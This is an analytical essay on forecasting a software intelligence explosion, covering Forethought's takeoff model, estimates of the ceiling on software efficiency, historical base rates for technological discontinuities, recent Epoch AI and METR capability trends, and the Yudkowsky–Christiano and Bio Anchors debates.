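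Image recognition shows a similar gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites a 2022 estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu, based on a statistical fit across many models, that better algorithms halved compute requirements every nine months. Hernandez and Brown tracked the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, and found that it fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 15 months. Their figure is closer to what a developer with fixed hardware would experience, because they held performance constant while the compute needed to reach it shrank. The methods also differ in other ways, so scale may not explain the whole gap.

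The correction greatly changes forecasts of a software intelligence explosion because the estimate of r falls in proportion to the measured growth rate of software. If the same research effort doubles efficiency every 15 months instead of every nine, an r of 2 becomes 1.2. If the doubling time is 13 months instead of seven, it becomes about 1.1. Forethought's takeoff model already lowers r to account for the fixed scale of hardware, so applying the full correction to its median of 1.2 would count the same effect twice. The correction should still be applied to models that use the average historical rate without such an adjustment.

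The recent pace of software progress also determines how fast a simulated explosion begins. With Forethought's three-month doubling time and median speed-up of eight, the first doubling takes about 11 days. If half of the recent pace came from growing compute that made existing algorithms more valuable, the same speed-up would start from a six-month doubling time, and the first doubling would take about 23 days.

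Progress at fixed compute could be faster than the table suggests, for several reasons. Most of these measurements concern pretraining, and Patel and Han believe that much of the progress of the last two years came from reinforcement learning. Ho points out that AI kept improving during a recent year when training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has observed that automated researchers could find many data improvements just by training models on different text and comparing them. If automation greatly speeds up that work, the slow pace of human researchers would be a poor guide to future progress.

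Forethought's notes add that the scale at which compute stops growing matters. Each increase in compute may make new algorithms worthwhile, and researchers then need time to find them. If AI took over research just after compute had grown a lot, to 10^32 FLOP for example, it might find many improvements that no one could have noticed at 10^27. This would raise the chance of a software intelligence explosion, even though the historical rate at fixed compute lowers it. The argument is speculative, since nobody knows how many such algorithms exist, but if it is right, measurements at 10^18 FLOP aren't enough to determine how likely an explosion is.

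Forecasters also have to match the software rate to the right scaling law. The historical rate measures progress partly against LSTMs, so it includes the benefit of the transformer's steeper scaling curve. A scaling law fitted to modern transformers already includes that benefit. A forecaster who multiplies compute by the historical software rate and then reads performance off the modern curve counts the benefit twice, and the error grows as compute increases.

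Projecting the average rate forward also requires an assumption about new designs, because the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct, again on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that progress consists of long periods of small refinements and a few large changes of architecture, and that future gains may also depend on finding fundamentally new designs. Now that transformers are the baseline, the old rate can continue only if refinements become much more productive or researchers find another improvement of comparable size. The record from 2012 to 2023 contains one such discovery, so it provides very little evidence about when to expect the next.

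## The ceiling on software efficiency

Historical data are a much better guide to how fast AI software improves than to how far it can improve. A model of accelerating progress still needs a limit, because without one, software becomes infinitely good within a finite time if r stays above 1. Some limit must exist, since, as Forethought puts it, no one will ever get the performance of a top human expert from the computing power of a basic calculator. Its model therefore sets a ceiling, called the effective limits, somewhere between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs) above the software that first automates AI research.

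### How a distant ceiling slows progress

In the model, r falls by the same amount each time software doubles:

new r = old r − (starting r / N)

N is the number of doublings between the starting point and the ceiling. After N/2 doublings, r has fallen to half its starting value, and at the ceiling it is zero and further research produces no improvement.

The ceiling therefore affects progress from the first doubling onwards. Acceleration ends when r falls to 1, after software has covered 1 − 1/(starting r) of the distance to the ceiling. The table shows how many OOMs software gains before then.

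| Starting r | Ceiling 6 OOMs away | Ceiling 11 OOMs away | Ceiling 16 OOMs away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 3.6 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.6 |

With Forethought's median values, a starting r of 1.2 and a distance of 11 OOMs to the ceiling, progress accelerates until software is about 70 times as good. After that, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The next table shows such a run, with λα at 0.3, a first doubling that takes 11 days, and the 11 OOMs treated as 36 doublings.

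| Doubling | r when it begins | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.2 | 11 days |
| 7th | 1.0 | 10 days |
| 19th | 0.6 | 18 days |
| 28th | 0.3 | 6 months |
| 34th | 0.1 | about 70 years |

Software gets halfway to the ceiling in less than seven months, but for practical purposes it never arrives.

Forethought has no direct evidence that r declines in this way, and warns that the rule could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen while software is still far from the limit, if large gains require experiments too big for the available compute. Or they might stay close to their current level until software is within one OOM of the limit. In that case, the run above would accelerate for about 10 OOMs instead of 1.8, even with the same ceiling.

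The assumed distance to the limits of software efficiency also affects the starting value of r. Forethought assumed that software was about 10 OOMs from its limits, so r would fall by 0.17 with each OOM gained. It also assumed that software would gain about 3 OOMs by 2030, and so lowered its median for r from 1.7 to 1.2. If the limits were 20 OOMs away, the same calculation would give a median of about 1.45. Raising the ceiling but leaving r at 1.2 therefore captures only part of the effect.

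### From ASARA to the brain

Forethought estimates the distance in two steps, using the human brain as an intermediate point. The first step compares the compute needed to train ASARA with the compute a human brain uses as a person grows up and learns a profession. Forethought assumes that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second and that learning lasts 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, for a total of 10^24 FLOP. For ASARA it assumes 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI expects the largest AI company to be able to use by the end of the decade. On these assumptions, ASARA's training is 4 OOMs less efficient than human learning. Because both figures are uncertain, Forethought widens the estimate to a range of 2 to 6 OOMs.

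The comparison is fair only if the two learners end up equally capable and need the same amount of compute to run. Forethought also assumes this when it treats a FLOP of ASARA's work as worth as much to AI research as a FLOP in an expert's brain. A company that can perform 10^21 FLOP per second could then run the equivalent of a million people. If it has 1,000 human researchers, its research labour would rise about 1,000-fold, close to the 900-fold increase that defines ASARA.

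The figure for the brain covers one lifetime and leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth. A developer who wanted to match human learning might also need compute to reproduce some of what evolution provided.

### From the brain to the limit

In the second step, Forethought estimates how much more efficient an ideal system could be than human learning. It names seven possible improvements and gives each a range. Some come from rough calculations, and others are guesses by people Davidson interviewed.

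| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain | Basis | What it assumes about the paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much more data | 10 to 100,000 | Calculation from the Chinchilla scaling law | The brain scales roughly as today's networks do |
| Only relevant data | 3 to 10 | Calculation from hours of study | Little, since any learner could benefit |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 | Guess | Little |
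| A brain better than most experts' | 3 to 100 | Rough calculation from IQ | The same general design as the brain |
| No physical constraints of a living brain | 3 to 10 | Guess | A brain-like design without the body's limits |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 | Guess | A new paradigm |
| Knowledge written in by hand | 3 to 10 | Guess | A new paradigm, if it replaces much of the learning |

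Multiplying the low ends gives about 4 OOMs, and multiplying the high ends gives about 14. Forethought considers the high end extreme and suspects that some gains are counted more than once, so it reduces 14 to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs from the first step gives a final range of 6 to 16.

An expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day on focused study, while an AI system could spend all 24, which would give it at least three times as much relevant data. The gap is wider still because people also spend time on unrelated subjects such as poetry and history. For differences between brains, Forethought estimates that doubling the computation in lifetime learning is worth about 30 IQ points, so an extra 100 points would correspond to a tenfold increase in compute. This extrapolates the IQ scale well beyond the range in which anyone can check it.

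The total would be 6 or 20 OOMs only if every value fell at the same end of its range. If we draw each value independently, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and leave out Forethought's reduction, about 90% of the totals fall between 10 and 16 OOMs, with an average of 13. Forethought instead treats every distance from 6 to 16 OOMs as equally likely. Its wider spread is reasonable at the low end because the guesses probably aren't independent. Someone who is too optimistic about better data may well be too optimistic about better algorithms.

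### Is the brain short of data?

The largest single factor is based on a scaling law for today's networks. The Chinchilla rule is to train on about 20 tokens for each parameter. Forethought counts the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses as parameters and assumes that a person takes in one data point per second. A person would then take in 10^9 data points in thirty years, far fewer than the 2 × 10^15 needed to follow the rule. A smaller network trained on far more data should reach the same error with much less compute. Tamay Besiroglu calculated the reduction at 4.5 orders of magnitude.

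The result depends on what counts as a data point. People may observe and react about ten times a second, which would make the brain's shortage of data ten times smaller.

More seriously, the calculation conflicts with the first step of the estimate. Saving 4.5 OOMs on 10^24 FLOP leaves about 3 × 10^19 FLOP. If the brain obeyed the Chinchilla law, a network trained with that much compute would match the brain. But in the first step, Forethought assumed that AI would need 10^28 FLOP to do an expert's work. The lower figure is also only about three times the compute of the largest runs in Patel and Han's experiment, which produced models suited to fairly easy multiple-choice tests.

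The two steps fit together only if the brain's learning algorithm is far better than the one today's networks use. Given enough data, the brain's algorithm would have to reach expert level with 3 × 10^19 FLOP, about 8.5 OOMs less than ASARA needs. It would also have to benefit from extra data as much as a transformer does. Forethought acknowledges that the brain might have completely different optimal scaling, but still finds it very plausible that the brain is short of data, because no animal lives the thousands of years it would need to learn from much more. That argument supports some gain but no particular number, which may be why the range begins at 10.

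To reach Forethought's ceiling, developers would first have to build something that learns as efficiently as a brain and then give it vastly more data. They might get all of these gains within the current paradigm if refining transformers is enough for the first step. But if the brain's advantage comes from a different kind of learning, as Byrnes believes, most of the gains require a paradigm change.

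Forethought's factor of 3 to 30 for a fundamentally better learning algorithm is small by comparison. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated that switching from LSTMs to transformers increased efficiency by a factor of 352 at 2023 compute budgets, more than ten times the top of that range. Forethought's factor applies to a learner that is already as good as the brain, and such a learner may have less room to improve. But the estimate includes no reason why improvement should stop at a factor of 30.

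Data are another constraint. Improvements in the amount, relevance and quality of data make up 8.5 of the 14 OOMs at the high end, and someone would have to produce those data. One reader of the paper objected that recent progress had used up an existing stock of text, and that automated researchers can't find another internet's worth. Davidson agreed that neglecting data is one of the model's biggest weaknesses, but replied that AI systems could write practice environments and worked examples for the skills they most need. Internet text teaches those skills badly, so material designed to teach them might do much better. If he is right, the ceiling depends partly on how well AI systems can produce training material for other AI systems.

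### The dispute over the largest factors

The most persistent critic in the paper's discussion thread asked why a better learning algorithm should be worth a factor of 3 to 30 rather than 300 or three million. The critic saw nothing in the paper that ruled out the larger numbers, and noted that physical laws barely restrict them. The same objection applied to the factor of 300 for data quality. The critic worried that readers would take a forty-page paper with equations and thousands of simulated outcomes as evidence about the size of an intelligence explosion, when the limit that largely determines that size came from guesses.

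Davidson conceded a good deal. He described the factor for fundamental improvements as a catch-all for everything that the other headings had missed, and called it especially ungrounded. He had included it after a reviewer pointed out that further improvements of this kind were possible, because leaving them out would have biased the estimate downwards. He agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in his simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. He did not accept that the paper contained no evidence about their size, and he gave five reasons:

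1. The returns to research may already be below 1, in which case an explosion would fade early.
2. Ten OOMs is a very large gain by historical standards, comparable to all the progress ever made in computing hardware, so r could well fall below 1 along the way.
3. The gap between ASARA and human learning tells us something about how much room there is.
4. Readers can follow the reasoning behind several of the factors beyond the brain, such as the shortage of data and the differences between people.
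5. The interviews turned up several plausible large gains, when they might have turned up none.

His first two reasons are good evidence that an explosion might stop long before it reaches the ceiling, but they don't help locate the ceiling. The gap to the brain does help, at least with the first 2 to 6 OOMs. Only his last two reasons concern what lies beyond the brain, and they are much better evidence of room for improvement than of an upper bound. The critic's point about the largest factors therefore stands. Davidson responded by adding warnings to the paper, including one that fundamental improvements and freedom from physical constraints could plausibly be worth more than his highest estimates.

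Lukas Finnveden, another participant, showed that the factors multiply to 14 OOMs, rather than the 12 the paper had originally given as the high end. He also doubted that 14 was too extreme to believe, since the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced, while this part of the estimate starts from the brain. He corrected the high end but kept the reduced figure of 10 in the model. A run with a higher limit mainly raised the chance of the most extreme outcomes.

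Finnveden also objected to the historical evidence for a low ceiling. Epoch AI had found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and Davidson had noted that no one had confidently measured a much larger gain. Finnveden pointed out that this evidence is about doing the same thing with less compute, while the forecast is about doing more with the same compute, which may have a much higher limit.

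Forethought makes the same distinction in a footnote, saying that no one could train AGI with the compute GPT-4 uses to process its input once. By Forethought's numbers, learning 4 OOMs more efficient than a person's would produce an expert with 10^20 FLOP, about 28 hours of brain activity. At 10 OOMs, producing one would take 10^14 FLOP, or a tenth of a second. The high end is therefore believable only if it means that a system trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform as well as human-style learning would with 10^34.

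No one knows what human-style learning would achieve with 10^34 FLOP, because no one has a scaling law for the brain. For language models, Davidson suggested a way to measure how much performance has improved at a fixed amount of compute. Researchers could train the best possible model today with GPT-2's compute, then use the old scaling curves to work out how much compute would have been needed to match it in GPT-2's time. He knew of no one who had done this. The method works only if the old curve eventually reaches the new model's performance.

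### Limits in other forecasts

In March 2025, five months before the paper on software, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compared software with two other sources of effective compute. It estimated that software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. Better chip designs could add another 6, and robots building more chip factories another 5. Capturing all of the sun's energy from space would allow 9 more.

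They count 3 OOMs as roughly one step between GPT generations, such as from GPT-2 to GPT-3. By that measure, software could provide about four steps and better chips about two. This conversion, like Forethought's later forecast, assumes that the recent relationship between effective compute and ability will continue.

Davidson and colleagues also suggest that the limits affect one another. New chip designs, or a larger stock of chips, would allow software improvements that weren't possible on the old hardware. This fits the finding that some algorithms show their advantage only at large scale. A software ceiling estimated for today's chips might therefore rise after software had almost reached it.

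Other researchers expect progress to fade much sooner. According to Forethought, Erdil and Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last more than one OOM of algorithmic progress. In a separate discussion, Davidson's median guess was that an accelerating phase, if one happened at all, would last 2 to 3 OOMs. These figures are compatible with a ceiling 11 OOMs away, because Forethought's rule ends the acceleration after 1.8 OOMs when r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is at that distance.

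GATE's software ceiling covers only deep learning, while Forethought's includes fundamentally better learning algorithms. A forecaster who used one model's ceiling in the other could therefore greatly overstate or understate the room for progress.

### What a proven bound looks like

Computer scientists can sometimes prove that an algorithm is close to the best possible. Sorting a list by comparing two items at a time is a standard example. A list of n different items has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and each comparison has two possible results. With k comparisons, an algorithm can tell apart at most 2^k orders, so in the worst case it needs at least

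log₂(n!)

comparisons. For a million items, that is about 18.5 million. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, never needs more than about 19 million. No researcher, human or artificial, will ever reduce that number by more than about 2.5%.

The proof works because the task is exact and the permitted operations are known. The bound applies only to programs that sort by comparing items. A program that sorts numbers into bins by their digits makes no comparisons, and for long lists of short numbers it can be faster than any method the proof covers.

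Physics sets limits that don't depend on the choice of algorithm. Landauer's principle gives a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Davidson roughly estimates that this would allow 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. The brain gets about 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, if it does 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts. Hardware could therefore become about 6 orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain, and in principle reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could go further.

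This bound limits how many operations a joule of energy can power. It doesn't limit how much a system can learn from each operation, so it doesn't restrict any of the seven factors in Forethought's estimate. Proving a comparable bound on learning would require an exact description of the task, which no one has for AI research. The proof would also have to cover every possible learning algorithm. A proof about transformers wouldn't apply to other designs, just as the proof about comparison sorting doesn't apply to other ways of sorting.

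### The ceiling after a change of paradigm

The ceiling on software efficiency could be the most that developers can get from one kind of system, as in GATE, or the most that anyone can get from any software on given hardware. A new paradigm could exceed the first limit but not the second. Forethought means something close to the second but measures it in orders of magnitude of effective compute, a unit that comes from the scaling laws of today's systems.

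Suppose that researchers discover the brain's learning algorithm just after they build ASARA, and that it immediately closes the 4-OOM gap to human learning. The ceiling would then be 7 OOMs away instead of 11. Under the declining-r rule, r would fall from 1.2 to about 0.76, so the breakthrough would turn accelerating progress into slowing progress. That would be correct if improvements to brain-like systems came from the same shrinking stock of ideas as improvements to transformers. Byrnes instead expects a new kind of system that is easy to improve once someone has found it.

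The remaining distance is even harder to interpret if the new paradigm scales differently. In the paradigm Davidson imagined, where doubling compute has the same effect as a thousandfold increase today, 11 OOMs on the old scale would equal fewer than four doublings on the new one. A fifth doubling would put software above its supposed maximum, and the rule would give a negative r. If a discovery let AI do something that the old methods couldn't do with any amount of compute, software would be above any finite ceiling on the old scale.

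A forecaster can avoid these results by treating the ceiling as a limit on the current paradigm and giving the next one its own ceiling and its own r. The estimate of 6 to 16 OOMs would then have to shrink. Excluding the gains from a fundamentally better learning algorithm and hand-written knowledge takes away 1 OOM at the low end and 2.5 at the high end. Excluding the allowance for the brain's supposed shortage of data, which depends on applying a transformer's scaling law to a different kind of learner, takes away another 1 to 5. That leaves about 4 to 12.5 OOMs before any reduction for double counting. This range still includes the 2 to 6 OOMs between ASARA and the brain, and no one has shown that today's kind of network can close that gap.

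## Whether smooth past trends justify a smooth model

A forecaster can accept that scaling laws, rates of software progress and ceilings all belong to one paradigm, and still use history to defend a smooth model. AI researchers have changed their methods several times, and broad measures of AI performance have kept rising fairly steadily. The trend might continue through future changes of method too, so a model could extrapolate it without representing those changes.

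The argument that smooth past trends justify a smooth model assumes that past trends already include changes of method, that those trends stayed smooth, and that future changes will resemble past ones closely enough to average out too. The first assumption is much more certain than the other two. Hardly anyone disputes it, since the record of language models includes the move from LSTMs to transformers and the growth of reinforcement learning.

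### The case for continuity

The best-known defence of continuity is "Takeoff speeds", a 2018 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano's essay revisited some of the economist Robin Hanson's older arguments and added new ones. Christiano predicted that world output would complete a four-year doubling before it first doubled in a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that has almost as large an effect on the world.

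Christiano's argument depends on what people are trying to improve. If many developers compete to make AI useful, they have a strong incentive to make any easy improvement as soon as they can, so usefulness should rise steadily. Features that nobody is trying to improve can change much more abruptly. Christiano also thought that AI applications had so far depended relatively little on key insights, and he saw nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the general pattern.

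The AI Futures Project makes a similar assumption when it extrapolates METR's trend in task length. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most claims about the limits of the current paradigm, because deep learning has overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years. The project concedes that benchmark trends sometimes break, and it defends the straight-line extrapolation only for "at least the next few years".

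A participant in an online discussion of Davidson's model thought it covered even wildly different architectures with different learning algorithms, provided that the advances were incremental and together roughly followed long-running trends. They agreed that the model assumes developers can reach AGI without a large, sudden breakthrough. The disagreement is therefore about whether the next paradigm will arrive through small enough advances.

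### How often technologies jump

Historical base rates come from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) by the research group AI Impacts, which measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record has been rising by 2 units a year and then rises by 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts counted a discontinuity as large if it was at least 100 years, and called a large one robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation.

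AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found at least one large, robust discontinuity in 12 of them (32%). Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, caused these discontinuities. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32% is a loose upper bound for similar technologies. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those 12 met AI Impacts' stricter standard, the rate would be 8%.

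These figures give the second premise some support. On average, large robust discontinuities contributed only 14% of a trend's total progress. Telecommunications capacity, measured as bandwidth times distance, rose smoothly from 1840 to 2015, even though engineers replaced copper cables with optical fibre. Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a discontinuity of ten years or more. The rating of the best chess program rose steadily from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, which helped make deep neural networks the standard method in image recognition, was only a few years ahead of earlier results. However, the trend used to judge AlexNet covered just two years of competitions.

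Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them hard to find in a fast-moving field. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a ten-year discontinuity is a jump of ten orders of magnitude, and a large discontinuity, of a hundred years, is a jump of a hundred orders of magnitude. Davidson puts a gap of four orders of magnitude between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. AI Impacts would count a sudden jump across that gap as about four years of progress, too little to record. The absence of recorded discontinuities in AI is therefore weak evidence against the jumps that matter most in a takeoff model.

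Changes of slope matter too, and they were slightly more common than large robust jumps. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), lead author Katja Grace counted a relatively sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity of some size. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The table gives examples from the study.

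| Trend | Development | Progress before | Progress after | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest superconducting temperature | A new ceramic material, 1987 | 0.41 K a year | 5.7 K a year | 140 years |
| Aircraft speed record | Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 19 years |
| Land speed record | Jet-propelled vehicles | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | Under 10 years against a single long trend |
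| Books produced in Western Europe | Printing press | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years | Over 100 years, but not robust |
| Brightest artificial light | Argon flashes, then lasers | About 0.5% a year | About 90% a year | About 1,000 years, but not robust |

Superconductors are the closest parallel to a new AI paradigm that starts out unimpressive. Physicists had understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 K. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, which was surprising given the theory but not far above the trend in record temperatures. Related materials then raised the record to around 125 K by 1988, so the size of the first step was a poor guide to the gains that followed.

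### A record is not an average

Averaging makes an aggregate smooth when many small, fairly independent changes contribute to it. Suppose that twenty refinements a year each add 0.05 orders of magnitude to software efficiency on average, with a standard deviation of the same size. Together they add one order of magnitude a year, with a standard deviation of only 0.22. In general,

relative spread of the total = relative spread of one change / √(number of changes)

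Quadrupling the number of refinements halves the relative spread. The rule also requires that no single change dominates the total, so it doesn't exclude the possibility of one change worth several years of ordinary refinements.

Grace also points out that the speed of the fastest car is a record, so it depends only on the best method at the time. Another method can improve for years without affecting the record, as long as it stays below it. This complicates her expectation that narrow, jumpy trends average out into smooth broad ones, with the top speed of all cars rising more smoothly than the top speed of Volkswagens.

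The record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919 because aircraft, which had improved fairly gradually, entered the contest late. Ships had held the record until then, and their speed had increased gradually for about eighty years. Aircraft had been improving faster since 1903, but they couldn't compete until their range reached about 1,600 miles. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in a modified bomber, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first aircraft had had enough range in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds.

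Intercontinental missiles had to make a similar jump, because an unpowered missile can cross an ocean only if it is already travelling extremely fast. Grace points out that someone could have predicted the jump by watching rockets, but not from the record for delivering weapons across the Atlantic alone.

The best AI score on a benchmark is also a record. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like algorithm will spend years as an obscure research topic, the record will not reflect its progress until it overtakes language models. If the algorithm can compete on every task from the start, the trend might bend upwards when it takes the lead. If it first has to cross a threshold, such as learning to use a computer at all, its first scores could be far above the old trend. A forecaster would need data on the obscure method to know which to expect, however smooth the main trend looks.

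### Two AI trends that became steeper

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. In an update with data up to September 2026, Epoch AI put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

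METR's data show a similar bend. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported that the length of tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates, including one by the UK AI Security Institute in May 2026, put the doubling time at about four months. METR's result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The series can therefore no longer show clearly whether the trend is bending again.

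A forecaster who expected task length to double every 196 days would have predicted a 13-fold increase over two years. A four-month doubling time gives a 64-fold increase, so the forecast is too low by a factor of about five. The old trend would reach the same level about 15 months later, which is a moderate error for someone predicting when AI will pass a milestone. The error matters more in a takeoff model that uses the trend's slope to set how fast automated research begins.

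The trends may have steepened because reasoning models convert compute into benchmark performance at a better rate than earlier models. If so, the faster pace could continue while compute keeps growing. Another explanation, suggested by Kokotajlo, is that developers rapidly increased the share of compute they spent on reinforcement learning. In that case, the pace should fall once that share can't grow much further. Both changes happened at about the same time, because developers used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning models.

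Epoch AI's estimated turning point comes several months before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, but the estimate is fitted to too few leading models to be precise, so the dates are inconclusive. The Capabilities Index does not yet show the slowdown that should eventually follow a one-off boost. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. This makes a brief boost unlikely, but a boost lasting several years remains possible.

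AI's help with research could also have contributed to the steeper slope. The AI Futures Project notes that many AI researchers say AI already speeds up their work, but the project doesn't know by how much. If the speedup is substantial, the recent trend already includes some of the feedback loop that takeoff models contain. A forecaster who adds the loop to that trend would then count some of it twice.

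The second premise therefore holds better for the level of these trends than for their slope. Neither measure jumped when reasoning models arrived, but the old slope soon predicted both poorly.

### What a new method does to the value of compute

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky objects to absorption, the claim that a trend in compute already accounts for new methods. He argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. We can graph the first, but the second is much harder to quantify, and Yudkowsky says we know almost nothing about the third.

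His example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 forecast that supercomputers would perform 10 trillion operations per second by 2010. They did so in 2008. Moravec had estimated that the brain uses about this much computation, so he also forecast strong AI for around 2010, and that didn't happen. The smooth trend in hardware was real, but it wasn't enough to predict what the hardware could do with the methods of the day.

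The AI Futures Project considers the same forecast a relative success, because Moravec probably did better than most of his contemporaries would have. If AGI arrives around 2030, he will have predicted a 22-year wait for something that took 42. That is quite good for a forecast of an unprecedented technology, but a similar error would make a forecast of takeoff speed almost useless, since takeoff models are meant to distinguish a one-year takeoff from a five-year one.

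Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that Yudkowsky had misread Bio Anchors, and that the report was meant to put bounds on the date of transformative AI rather than pinpoint it. Cotra had estimated when developers could afford one route, training a very large model with something like present methods. She argued that by then someone would plausibly have succeeded by that route or a cheaper one. A new paradigm could therefore bring the date forward, but the original route would still be available if none appeared.

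The bound holds only if the large-model route works. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, and expected the exact GPT design to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought a slightly modified design probably would work, given decades to develop new training methods and environments. Models descended from GPT-3 have since improved far beyond what Yudkowsky expected of the unchanged design, but developers also changed how they train them. The outcome therefore favours Karnofsky's version of the claim, but doesn't show that the original design would have been enough.

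They also disagreed about how soon to expect a new paradigm. Yudkowsky wrote that if AGI arrived as late as 2040, it would come by a route that forecasters in 2021 didn't know how to take. Karnofsky replied that deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs of the previous decade. He added that paradigm shifts may have been more frequent before 2012, but probably because the field was making less progress. His explanation suggests that researchers look for new paradigms when the current one stalls. If so, a long run of success would make a shift less likely in the near term but give little information about what happens after the success ends.

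Cotra's upper bound has held up better than her central date. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of her report's disputed assumptions proved right but that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and later dates come mainly from people who expect the current paradigm to fail. An earlier arrival would be consistent with her upper bound, but a valid bound can still be far from a good estimate.

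Byrnes accepts the bound in principle but considers it irrelevant in practice. He agrees that simulated evolution would eventually produce human-level AI, but says it might need more compute than anyone could use by 2100, and he expects people to find better algorithms long before then. He says the rest of the Bio Anchors calculation is of little use to someone who thinks AGI requires breakthroughs. In his view, developers will abandon the present methods that the trend describes.

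Another reason Karnofsky's defence doesn't extend to takeoff models is that an extra route to AGI can only bring its date forward, but can make takeoff either shorter or longer. Suppose current methods would automate 20% of cognitive tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2040, a takeoff of ten years. If a new paradigm automates everything in 2033, takeoff lasts three years. If it instead automates the first 20% in 2026 and then stalls, while current methods still automate the rest by 2040, takeoff lasts fourteen years. The dates for current methods are therefore the latest at which each milestone could arrive, but the time between them is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the length of takeoff.

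### When AI does the research

People made almost all of the discoveries behind the historical trends. Takeoff models project those trends into a period when AI does the research, usually by multiplying the pace of all software progress by the same factor. Using a single factor leaves the mix of refinements and new paradigms unchanged.

The same historical trend can lead to different rates of future progress, depending on what AI speeds up. Suppose half of past progress came from refinements and half from occasional new paradigms. If AI makes both arrive ten times as fast, average progress also becomes ten times as fast. If it speeds up refinements tenfold but new paradigms only twofold, average progress becomes six times as fast, and a larger share of it comes from refinements, which may soon run out. If it speeds up refinements tenfold and new paradigms fiftyfold, average progress becomes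 thirty times as fast.

AI Impacts' data are weak evidence that more research does not necessarily bring more jumps. The number of researchers grew enormously over the twentieth century, but Grace found no obvious increase in the rate of discontinuities since 1800, and seven of the nine robust discontinuous events since 1900 happened by 1960. However, nine events from a hand-picked set of trends are very few, and when the underlying trend is faster, a jump has to be larger to count as ten years of progress. Grace also lists as an open question whether discontinuities come more often from insights than from familiar methods of improvement.

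Automated researchers could explore unfashionable ideas that no company would currently pay people to pursue. This would help if small experiments were enough to identify the good ideas. It might help much less if a new paradigm looked worse than existing methods until someone tested it at great expense. Employers could also direct automated researchers towards refinements with quick, measurable benefits. The record of human research contains little evidence about any of these possibilities.

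Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange about the essay, Yudkowsky answers that a small difference in the strength of a feedback loop can produce a huge difference in its results. In a nuclear reactor, for example, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each generation is 0.999 times as large as the last, the number of neutrons falls to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value after 10,000 generations. If each is 1.001 times as large, the number grows about 22,000-fold.

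This is a stronger objection to drawing a straight line through past results than to takeoff models. The growth law already has such a threshold at r = 1, so a model with smooth inputs can produce an abrupt acceleration. The law can't predict a discovery that changes r, and steady progress at the old value doesn't show how likely such a discovery is.

### One large shift in a smooth record

Yudkowsky's main example of a large shift is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano considers it a poor guide to AI, because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas developers will try to make AI useful at every stage. Yudkowsky accepts this difference but stresses that relatively few genetic changes turned an animal that could do no science into one that could build nuclear reactors. He infers that some small changes in the design of a mind produce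 many new abilities at once.

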